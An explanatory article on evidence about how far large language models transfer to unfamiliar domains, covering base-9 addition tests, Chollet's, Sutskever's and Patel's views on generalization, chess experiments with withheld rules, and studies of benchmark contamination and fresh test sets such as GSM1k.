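# How far large language models transfer to new domains: the evidence

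## What counts as a new domain for a language model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time, picking each piece according to what the preceding text makes likely. These models write software, translate between languages and work on problems in research mathematics, and researchers disagree about why they can do so many things. Training may give a model skills that carry over to problems unlike any in its training data, or the data may be so broad that few such problems exist. Transfer is better performance on one kind of task because of training on another, and measuring it requires some way to tell when a task is new to the model.

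### How developers train a model

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called weights, usually billions of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers split a huge corpus into tokens (words or fragments of words) and run the model over it. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that point is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, and the training procedure adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The model gets better at predicting what follows "27 + 62 =" without anyone programming in the rules of addition. The changed weights may encode a memorised answer, a working procedure for adding, or some mixture of the two.

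A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, or an agent that carries out tasks with tools. Developers show the model examples of good answers, collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, and set graded tasks. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with automatic tests suit this method because a computer can score millions of attempts. So a model may have trained heavily on a subject that rarely appears on the web, if the developer built graded tasks for it.

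Outsiders mostly cannot check whether a domain was in a model's training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a fuller account. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens, from sources that include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), the company's own crawler, licensed collections, conversations that users agreed to share, and physical texts. Reinforcement learning appears only as "prompts and preference data", with no list of tasks, so a reader cannot tell whether Claude practised addition in base 9, or how often.

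Anthropic is typical in this respect. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, which grades these summaries, complained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most developers name Common Crawl without giving the version they used, and that none lists the websites it crawls. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab later counted 80 summaries and 46 models without one. It gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the best grades went mainly to small open projects such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large developers annually, reports that the average fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in one year and that training data was among the most opaque areas. The 2025 edition also added new indicators and companies, so the two averages are not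 fully comparable.

Even a complete list of a model's training documents would not be enough to show whether a domain is new to it. The relevant measure for transfer is coverage, the extent to which the training data already contain a task, close variants of it, or the method that solves it. Searching for the exact wording of a test question finds the most obvious overlap, which researchers call contamination, but it can miss a method that the data describe in other words.

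### Four degrees of novelty

The mildest kind of novelty is a new instance of a known problem type. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of mathematics problems that pairs training questions with test questions. In one pair, a model is trained to count the rectangles that the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon can form, then tested on a dodecagon. The dodecagon involves more cases, but the method for working through them is the same.

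Tasks that require a new combination of known steps are more demanding, and success on them is called compositional generalization. In another *OMEGA* pair, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, finding the roots of polynomials. The test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. The polynomials factor into (*x*³ − 1)(*x*² + 1) and (*x*² − 4)(*x*² + 1), so the answer is *x*² + 1. A solver who has both skills needs only to see that they can be combined.

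A domain can also be new because it has new rules or symbols. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked models whether chess openings were legal on a board where knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. They also had models run programs in an invented language, identical to Python except that it counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. A model that has learned chess and Python already has the concepts it needs for these tasks, but the changed rules lead to different correct answers.

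The most distant kind of new domain is a field whose concepts are absent from the training data. Examples are hard to find for current commercial models, because any field with a name has probably left text on the web. Researchers can create this situation artificially with a vintage language model, which is trained only on text from before a chosen date. For example, quantum mechanics would be a new domain for a model trained only on text from before 1900.

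These degrees overlap, and a problem can fit two of them at once. *OMEGA* includes a counting question that looks routine: how many words of length *n* can one form from three letters, if each letter may appear at most *n* − 1 times? The training examples teach the model to split such questions into cases. For a general *n* there are too many cases, and it is better to count every possible word and subtract the few that break the limit, which gives 3ⁿ − 3. The practised method is nearly useless here, even though the type of question is familiar. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 concludes that generalization is a continuous spectrum, a matter of how far a model can extrapolate from what it has seen. That seems right, though it makes the distance hard to measure without knowing what the model has seen.

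### Out-of-distribution in what respect

A model's training distribution is the kinds of text and tasks it was trained on, with their relative frequencies. Researchers call a task out-of-distribution when it is unlike that mixture. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for agents that learn by acting in an environment, this label does not specify whether the change is in the starting conditions, what the agent can observe, how the environment responds, or what earns a reward. For language, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) sorts published tests into six types, including generalization across tasks, languages and subject domains, and a model may pass one type and fail another.

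A task can be new to a language model in some respects and familiar in others. Adding two 60-digit numbers in ordinary notation is new in length, and almost certainly new as a particular sum, but its rules and symbols are familiar. Adding 27 and 62 in base 9 is short and uses familiar digits, but the rule is unfamiliar. Spelling can also change while the knowledge a question requires stays the same. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) put single-letter typing errors into 5% of the words in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%. Anyone who reports that a model "fails out of distribution" therefore has to say which feature changed and which stayed the same.

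### A matched comparison: 27 + 62 in two bases

A matched comparison tests the same problem in a familiar and an unfamiliar form, so the difference in score measures the effect of familiarity. Wu and colleagues did this with addition in ordinary base 10 and in base 9. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when its total reaches nine instead of ten.

| Column | Base 10 | Base 9 |
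|---|---|---|
| Right: 7 + 2 makes nine | Write 9, carry nothing | Write 0, carry 1 |
| Left: 2 + 6 makes eight | Write 8, carry nothing | Add the carried 1 to make nine; write 0, carry 1 |
| New column | Empty | Write the carried 1 |
| Answer | 89 | 100 |

Converting to base 10 confirms the right-hand result. In base 9, "27" means two nines plus seven, or 25, and "62" means six nines plus two, or 56. Their sum is 81, which is nine nines and is written "100" in base 9.

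Wu and colleagues gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a thousand two-digit additions in base 10 and a thousand in base 9. When it answered directly, it got 100% right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. When prompted to think step by step, it got 98.2% and 38.6%. GPT-4 seems to have learned a procedure for adding in base 10, or memorized answers, but much less of a general procedure for adding in any base.

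Other explanations for the drop have to be ruled out first. One is that GPT-4 ignored the instruction about the base. To test this, the experimenters asked it which number follows a given number in base 9. It was right 90% of the time, so misunderstanding the instruction can account for only a small part of the drop.

The unfamiliar form may also be harder in itself, as it is for 27 + 62, which needs two carries in base 9 and none in base 10. Carries reduce accuracy even in base 10. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had leading models of 2025 add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes fell on borderline columns, where the digits add up to 9 and the model carries wrongly, or add up to 10 and it fails to carry. The errors looked independent, so if each borderline column goes wrong with probability *p*, a sum with *n* of them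 comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that pattern holds, a test version with more borderline columns will produce a lower score however familiar its rules are. A fairer comparison would use 38 + 45, which is 83 in base 10 and 84 in base 9 and needs one carry in each.

Wu and colleagues concede that base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average than base-10 sums, and that there may be no objective measure of difficulty. But if the extra digits explained the difficulty, base 8 should be harder still, because its columns fill up sooner. When answering directly, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and only 23.4% in base 9. Base 8 is much more common in computing than base 9, so familiarity is the likelier cause of much of the gap.

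A drop in performance does not prove that a model lacks a skill, even if the drop comes entirely from unfamiliarity. GPT-4 did not do base-9 sums reliably from the instruction alone, but it got 88.4% of them right when the prompt included 16 worked examples. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

Equal scores in base 10 and a less familiar base would also be limited evidence of transfer. Models may have seen base 9 in training, and Wu and colleagues do not assume otherwise. A model can also convert the problem to base 10. In transcripts from *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), one solution to 66 + 50 in base 7 converts the numbers to 48 and 35, adds them in base 10 to get 83, and converts back to 146. Another adds column by column in base 7 and also gets 146. Both solutions receive the same score, although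 only the second applies the new rule throughout. The model is also always given the rule. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), which uses the same sum, classes the change of base as a simple intervention with no hidden state to infer, so the test cannot show whether a model could have worked out the rule for itself.

GPT-4's scores are now old, but smaller models still have trouble with changes of base. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models that write out long reasoning before answering. Each model had 32 attempts at each problem, with numbers of one to ten digits. The models got every base-10 addition right at least once, but on average they left 40% of base-7 multiplications unsolved, the worst result of the four combinations of base and operation. Longer numbers were also harder. One model with 7 billion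 weights left 6% of the three-digit base-7 multiplications unsolved and 74% of the four-digit ones. Each attempt was limited to 10,240 tokens, and base-7 multiplications used 7,391 on average, so some of these failures may have happened because the model ran out of tokens.

### Where researchers find new problems

Since they cannot inspect the training data of commercial models, researchers obtain novelty in four ways.

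- They use problems written after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's data end, such as the questions of a competition held later. The date is blurry (Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5 a knowledge cutoff of May 2026 but acquired some of its data as late as July), and a fresh problem may yield to an old method.
- They alter known problems, as with base 9. The alteration can add a difficulty of its own: in *MatheMagic* (2025), a test built from changed mathematical rules, a model did far better when an arithmetic operation got a meaningless new symbol than when it got the symbol of another operation, which suggests that much of the trouble lay in overriding the old meaning.
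- They turn to domains with scarce data, such as languages with few speakers online. Scarce is not absent, and outsiders can only estimate how much a model has seen.
- They control the training set themselves. Suresh and colleagues trained a small model on 650 million tokens of simple stories without typing errors, so that every typing error was certain to be new to it; but the corpus for Claude Opus 5 is at least fifteen thousand times larger, and results from the small model may not hold at that size.

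In *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues use an easier form of control. They take a finished open model and choose only its further training. The pretraining data remain as uncertain as before, but this method shows directly what the added training changes, and on which problems. Developers spend most of their effort on domains they can train and test, while users bring whatever problems they have, so it matters how far improvement in the trained domains carries over to others.

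## Three views of where the models' breadth comes from

GPT-4's results on base-9 addition fit more than one account of what training gives a model. It did badly at these sums, which it had probably seen little of, as one would expect if its abilities came from practice at particular tasks. But it did far better when the prompt included worked examples, so it already had some relevant ability. Researchers divide along similar lines over the wider evidence on language models. On the coverage view, models can do so many things because their training data already contain so many things. On the general-skills view, training on enough varied material produces procedures and habits that also work on unfamiliar problems. On the graded view, skills transfer less well as problems get further from the training data, and better when the model has feedback, tools and time to think. Few people hold any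 of these views in pure form. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given arguments for two of them.

### The coverage view

The coverage view takes its main distinction from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet. The paper separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires skill at tasks its makers did not prepare it for. At the time, AI researchers often judged programs by comparing them with people at particular games. Chollet objected that a game score depends heavily on the knowledge that developers build in (priors) and on how much practice the system gets (experience). Developers can keep adding either until the system reaches any level of skill they want at a chosen task. The score is therefore little guide to how the system would handle something new, and a chess program that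 beats the world champion may be unable to play checkers.

Chollet also gives a formula. Leaving out the weights for how much each task matters and how likely each course of training is, a system's intelligence over a range of tasks is the average of

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

All three quantities come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Generalization difficulty is the share of a task's solution that is missing from the shortest program that handles the training examples. Priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it picks up in training. Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.1 and master a task of difficulty 0.5. If the first needs experience of 0.1 and the second needs 0.9, they score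 0.5/(0.1 + 0.1) = 2.5 and 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. They are equally skilled at the task, but the first is five times as intelligent by this measure.

Chollet wrote this before ChatGPT existed, but his argument extends to language models. A developer who trains on trillions of tokens and then adds graded tasks in commercially important subjects may be giving the model skill in thousands of domains at once. The formula can't establish whether that is what happens. It divides by experience, so a model with enormous experience gets a low score even if it generalizes well. The conclusion that breadth comes mostly from training coverage also requires evidence that models can do little that is missing from their training. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to put his idea into practice, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of general AI,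 warns that the puzzles may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

Chollet has since accepted that some models can adapt to new tasks, and the open question for him is how efficiently they do it. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on the original ARC puzzles in December 2024, he wrote of "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models", in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced. The following month, in another comment on Willison's blog, he described a system that passes the test as having "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to cope with unfamiliar problems, but added that passing shows little about how much it has. ARC Prize still publishes his 2019 argument and defines general AI by whether a system learns as efficiently as a person.

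Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also compares models with people. In the November 2025 podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that language models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models did so well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged far behind. His example was a coding model that fixes one bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when told about the second.

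Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorizes the techniques. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student but even more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate variations. He also suspects that teams designing reinforcement learning tasks take inspiration, perhaps unintentionally, from the published tests they want a new model to do well on, which would make scores rise faster than usefulness.

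Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared people to learn vision and movement quickly. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared them, so he infers that people have a better learning method than models. His argument implies only that models transfer worse than people, not that they fail to transfer. He clarified days after the interview that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements, though "something important" would still be missing, as the technology news site The Decoder (2025) reported.

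The next month, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies now pay whole businesses to build training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks such as using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. People do not need to practise every program they might use before they start work. Patel argues to those who expect human-level AI soon that if models are about to learn on the job as people do, the environments are a waste of money, and if they are not, human-level AI is further off. Since the companies keep paying for the environments, Patel infers that they expect their models to keep generalizing poorly.

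Patel considers two replies. The first is that the environments may only have to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then invent a better way to learn. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's capacity for learning would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century, and he points out that an AI researcher would not need the PowerPoint skills that companies are also training. The second is that even a model that could learn Excel on the job might as well learn it once, in training, instead of again for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools, but thinks people who make this argument underestimate how much of a job is specific to one workplace. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a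 textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel saw the answer as an example of the problem, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and it isn't worth building a training pipeline for each such task.

Spending is indirect evidence, however. A company will buy an Excel environment whenever the extra reliability is worth more than the environment costs, even if most of the skill would have carried over from other training. The purchases show that transfer leaves a gap worth closing, but not how large the gap is. If Sutskever is right about the influence of published tests, companies may also buy some environments mainly to improve scores on launch day.

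In *LLMs can't jump*, the Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy (2026) argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump to new axioms. He takes this classification from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who illustrated it with a bag of beans. If all the beans in the bag are white and a handful came from the bag, one can deduce that the handful is white. If handful after handful from the bag is white, one can induce that all its beans are white. If there are white beans on the table next to the bag, one can guess that they came from it. This guess is an example of abduction, which means forming a hypothesis to explain something. In science, the hypothesis may be a new law.

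Zahavy's case study is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Newton's theory of gravity faced no crisis at the time. Its one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost no error to reduce, so induction could not have led to the new theory. Deduction could not have done so either, because it starts from axioms and Einstein needed new ones. Zahavy argues that Einstein simulated physical experience, imagining what a person would feel while falling from a roof or standing in an accelerating elevator, and concluded that gravity and acceleration were the same phenomenon. He concedes that a current model could plausibly derive the theory if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. He proposes giving AI systems a realistic simulated world to experiment in,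 but limits this proposal to the physical sciences.

The point about prediction errors fits a system that learns from measurements better than it fits a language model. Physicists had written about the clash between the new field theories and Newton's action at a distance, and Zahavy thinks it plausible that an AI could find such a contradiction in the literature. He also says that ARC puzzles require an abductive leap, since a solver sees only a few examples and no instructions. If so, the models that now solve them can perform some kind of abduction, which leaves only the part of his claim about physical simulation, and that is disputed. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) describes replies by Farmer, who denies that abduction needs a body, and Gangloff, who argues that the jump is several capacities that need separate tests. Zahavy has kept his position, and the version for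 a 2026 machine learning conference, *Position: LLMs can't jump*, has the same abstract. Researchers can test part of his claim with models trained only on text from before relativity.

Elchanan Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* (2026) that while a model's training data stay secret, nobody outside the company that trained it can verify that a discovery claimed for the model is new. The secrecy also protects the coverage view from refutation, because a defender can attribute any success to a training document that outsiders can't see.

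### The general-skills view

One argument for general skills is that they are the cheapest way to predict varied text. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, a compression program that uses the model's predictions can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits. The cost of storing a whole corpus this way is

bits to describe the model + the sum of −log₂ *p* over all tokens

The second term is the training loss summed over the corpus and converted to bits, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better. In 2008, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that discovery is a form of compression, driven by the search for simple programs that explain many observations. Zahavy opposes this theory.

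Addition shows why compression favors procedures. A table of every sum of two numbers with up to ten digits would need 10²⁰ entries. The method children learn needs 200 entries (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry), plus the instruction to work from right to left. A model has limited room in its weights, so if the corpus contains enough different sums, predicting them with the method takes less room than storing each one. The method also gives the right answer to sums that aren't in the corpus. A procedure for tracking what each person in a scene knows could work similarly. It would lower the loss on novels, court transcripts and emails, and the model could still use it on kinds of documents that weren't in the corpus.

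The simplest way to predict the training text may be narrower than the procedure a teacher would want a student to learn. If nearly all the sums in a corpus are in base 10, a rule for base 10 is simpler than a rule for every base, which is one possible explanation for GPT-4's trouble with base 9. Frequent items may also be easier to memorize than to work out. Zahavy cites work by Vafa and colleagues (2025) in which models fitted their data well but got the underlying structure wrong.

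Sutskever's description of pretraining fits the general-skills view. He told Patel that with more pretraining, "the model gets better at everything, more or less uniformly". In the same conversation, Patel suggested that pretraining might instead be like the diligent student's 10,000 hours of practice, which the model gets automatically because the practice is already somewhere in the data. Both explanations are compatible with a uniform gain, since a corpus that covers most of the web contains practice in almost everything. To tell the two explanations apart, someone has to remove a subject from the data and test how much of the skill remains.

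Marosi and Antal (2026) did this on a small scale in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained chess models on games without checks, so the models never saw an attack on a king, and then showed them the first check of an unfamiliar game. Among the legal replies, the models ranked the player's actual move first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models with normal training. The models had learned a good deal from ordinary chess about which moves are good, but much less about the rule that a player must respond to a check. In a related experiment, the replies to check stayed in the training text but did not count towards the loss, and a model with 64 million weights put about half its probability on moves that would be legal only if there were no check.

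The models learned the rule quickly once the missing training signal was restored. At best, they needed less than 1% of the data that an untrained model of the same size needed to reach the same level, or 3.1–7.5% counting a warm-up phase that contained none of the restored material. Marosi and Antal also tried teaching the models a scrambled version of the rule, which was equally hard to learn from scratch but no longer matched real escapes from check. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn it as to learn the true rule, so much of the saving came from what they already knew about chess. A text model with 7 billion weights regained Rust, a programming language that the experimenters had withheld, in a similar way. These results are good evidence that the rest of a corpus contributes to a skill. But check is closely related to the rest of chess, and Rust to other programming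 languages, so the results don't show how distantly related the other material can be and still help.

Reinforcement learning provides a separate argument. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a review of 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), that models trained on automatically graded puzzles "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans". They learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until something works. For example, a model might attempt the same algebra problem many times. In some attempts it happens to substitute its answer into the original equation, finds an error and tries another route, and those attempts are right more often. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely, including steps that have little to do with algebra, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that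 has stalled. Programmers and lawyers need those habits too, so practice in mathematics might help a model with code and contracts.

Sutskever mentioned the opposite possibility, which he called whimsical, that reinforcement learning may make models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused". Reinforcement learning scores each attempt as a whole, so it strengthens tricks that only work on graded puzzles along with habits that work anywhere. The habit of checking also helps only as far as the check is reliable. A model can verify the root of an equation by substitution, but it has no comparable way to verify a judgment that a witness is credible. Only experiments that train a model in one domain and test it in others can show which effect is larger.

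Some people in the industry already regard the models as general. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman gave no definition or test. Without one, his remark does little to settle this dispute, because a model with wide enough coverage could do a great many jobs with little transfer.

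### The graded view

On the graded view, the other two views each describe part of a continuum. The blogger shash42 says that a model's success depends on how far a task is from its training data and how heavily the developer has optimized the model for similar tasks. Once developers can describe the kind of question a test contains, they can produce matching training data and raise the score. But the number of possible kinds of task grows very fast. Ten types of document, ten industries and ten types of request make a thousand combinations, and what users want keeps changing, so models constantly meet tasks that nobody prepared them for. The blogger observes that models handle many of these tasks, for instance in coding, especially when they combine familiar ones. That would explain how a model can be useful to millions of people and still make the mistakes that bother Sutskever.

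Marosi and Antal's chess models show that training on one kind of position may not help with a closely related kind. They took a model that had never seen a check and trained it on 3,072 replies to checks by knights. Knights jump over other pieces, so a player cannot block their checks and must move the king or capture the knight. On new knight checks, the share of probability that the model gave to legal moves rose from 0.57 to 0.90. In positions where the only legal reply was to block an attack by some other piece, that share fell from 0.39 to 0.35. A person would see both as cases of one rule, to get the king out of check, but the model had apparently learned something much more specific.

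The graded view also holds that the same model can solve problems further from its training data under better conditions. shash42 counts thinking as a kind of optimization, provided that the model can check its own work. For example, suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and it can recognize a right answer. Then it succeeds within *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Ten attempts raise the success rate from 20% to 89% if *p* is 0.2, but only from 0.1% to about 1% if *p* is 0.001 because the problem is much further from anything in training. A model that cannot tell which of its attempts is right, and picks one at random, has the same success rate as it would with a single attempt.

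Developers have built this idea into their systems. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call the refinement loop the defining theme of that year's work on ARC puzzles. In this loop, a system writes a program for each puzzle and improves it over repeated rounds. The harness, the software that gives a model its task and stores its notes, can matter as much. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games with the standard harness. It reached 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society. A low score may therefore reflect a poor harness as well as a lack of skill.

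The weakness of the graded view is that it can fit almost any result, which also makes it easy to agree with. Unless researchers decide how far apart two tasks are before they run the test, they can call every success near and every failure far. Most chess players would have guessed that knight checks and blocks were close together. The view also doesn't specify how quickly accuracy falls as problems become less familiar. It is consistent with a fall from 95% to 90% between the most familiar problems and the strangest, in which case the general-skills view would be right for most purposes. It is also consistent with a fall to 10% after a small change of wording, in which case the coverage view would be.

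### What each view predicts

The views differ most clearly in the experimental results they lead us to expect. Most entries in the table are inferences from the arguments, and the views' proponents have not endorsed every entry.

| Question | Mostly coverage | General skills | Graded transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with training data | Scores drop sharply on questions with no close match in the data | Scores drop little | The drop grows with the size of the change |
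| Combining known skills | Models fail unless the data contain the combination | Models succeed once each part is reliable | Short combinations work and longer ones increasingly fail |
| Rare languages | Ability follows the amount of text in the language | A grammar and some examples are nearly enough | A grammar and feedback help, most of all in languages related to common ones |
| Unknown games | Models need practice on similar games | Models work out the rules about as efficiently as people | Models succeed with good notes and enough attempts, and struggle more as the rules get stranger |
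| Missing eras | Models repeat the ideas of their period | Models can reach later ideas from the evidence of the time | Models reach the next small step, or larger ones with hints |
| Open problems | Solutions apply published methods to problems that experts had neglected | Some solutions contain new methods | Most solutions combine known methods, and success is highest where a computer can check the answer |
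| Training across domains | Gains stay in the trained domain | Gains spread widely | Gains spread to similar domains and then fade |

The answer may differ from one ability to another. For example, a habit of checking results might transfer easily and vocabulary not at all. Training in mathematics would then improve a model's physics but not its Welsh.

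## How much do test scores owe to overlap with the training data?

If language models do well in many domains mostly because their training data cover those domains, their scores should drop sharply on questions with no close match in the data. A match can be a copy of the question, a reworded version, or a large amount of text that uses the same numbers and words. Researchers have measured how much each kind of match raises scores, mostly with models whose training data are public.

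### Copies and paraphrases

Developers usually look for leaked test questions by matching sequences of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a typical procedure. The developers split each test item into a question, an answer and sometimes a passage, and list every run of eight consecutive tokens. A program scans the training documents for these runs and extends each match token by token to measure how much of the item the document contains. The developers then delete documents that score above a threshold. They found little contamination, but they acknowledge that the program misses paraphrased or translated test items.

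A web page can contain a problem with the same solution as a test question without sharing a run of eight words with it. One question in GSM8K, a widely used test of school arithmetic, is how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. A web page might have the same problem about Maria, who posts three sheets to both her cousins every Monday and Thursday.

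In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call Maria's problem a semantic duplicate of James's, because learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Soft contamination is the presence of such duplicates in the training data. To find out how common it is, they searched the data of Olmo 3, an open model. They compared test items with 260 gigabytes of text, made up of all the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. A language model then judged whether the closest matches were real duplicates.

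They found duplicates for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. Standard filters caught few of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The search also found verbatim copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since corrected that error.

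The CodeForces figure is less certain than the MBPP one. The judge examined up to 500 candidates per item, so wrongly accepting just 1% would make nearly every item appear to have a duplicate (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 99%). In a check against hand-labelled pairs, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5%. A stronger model rechecked the pairs it flagged, which should have removed many of the errors, and the judge also missed some real duplicates. These errors hardly matter for MBPP, because about 40% of the candidates were duplicates. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, a task so routine that any corpus with much Python would probably contain an equivalent.

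To measure how much duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three tests in half. They further trained Olmo 3 on one half, using either exact copies of the questions or reworded equivalents, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves and on a control test from a related area.

| Test (percent correct) | Before | Exact copies: practised half / other half | Equivalents: practised half / other half | Control test: before / after equivalents |
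|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, reasoning about stories | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | 28.3 / 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 50.1 / 49.3 |
| MBPP, Python exercises | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 / 67.0 |

Training a model on reworded versions of 125 stories from the MuSR test raised its score by more than 20 points, and the gain was just as large on the 125 stories left out of training. Training on texts that only resembled the stories had almost no effect. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for a gain that extends to unseen items in the same test but not beyond it, as seemed to happen with MuSR.

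The evidence that the gain stops there is weak. The control for MuSR was a set of detective stories, which may have been too hard for Olmo 3, since it scored close to chance on them. The control for ZebraLogic was a science exam. Only MBPP had a closely related test as its control, another set of Python exercises called HumanEval. The gain did spread to HumanEval, where scores rose by almost 12 points, more than on MBPP itself.

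Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches to an MBPP item were duplicates, or roughly 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They built a training set with equivalents of 125 MuSR stories at that rate and trained three small models on it. After ten passes, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other MuSR stories than models trained without the equivalents. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the model trained without them got worse. The rate was realistic for each story, but together the equivalents made up one in twenty training examples, so the models trained heavily on one kind of question. The result is good evidence that such training can make a ten-point difference to a test score. It is weaker evidence about any particular commercial model, because nobody outside the company knows how much of this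 training the model has had.

Some developers now search for overlap in meaning as well as wording. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, describes a filter that shortlists pairs of similar training and test items and has a language model classify each pair. It flagged about 3% of the shortlisted pairs as severe contamination. One of its categories is "method leakage", in which a training item reveals how to solve the test item. It is hard to say how much such a filter should remove, because removing every document that teaches the method would remove the subject from the training data.

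### Fresh and altered tests

Researchers can avoid the search by writing new questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K and written by people without help from language models. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems in 15 minutes (4.4 on average, compared with 4.1), so harder questions are unlikely to explain a lower score on GSM1k.

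The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new test. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse on it, and models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, as expected if they had partly memorized it. But the leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both tests, and even Phi-2, a small model whose score dropped 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems. Either the leading developers had filtered their data better, or their models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen the originals. Zhang and colleagues favor the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to filter the data for only its largest model.

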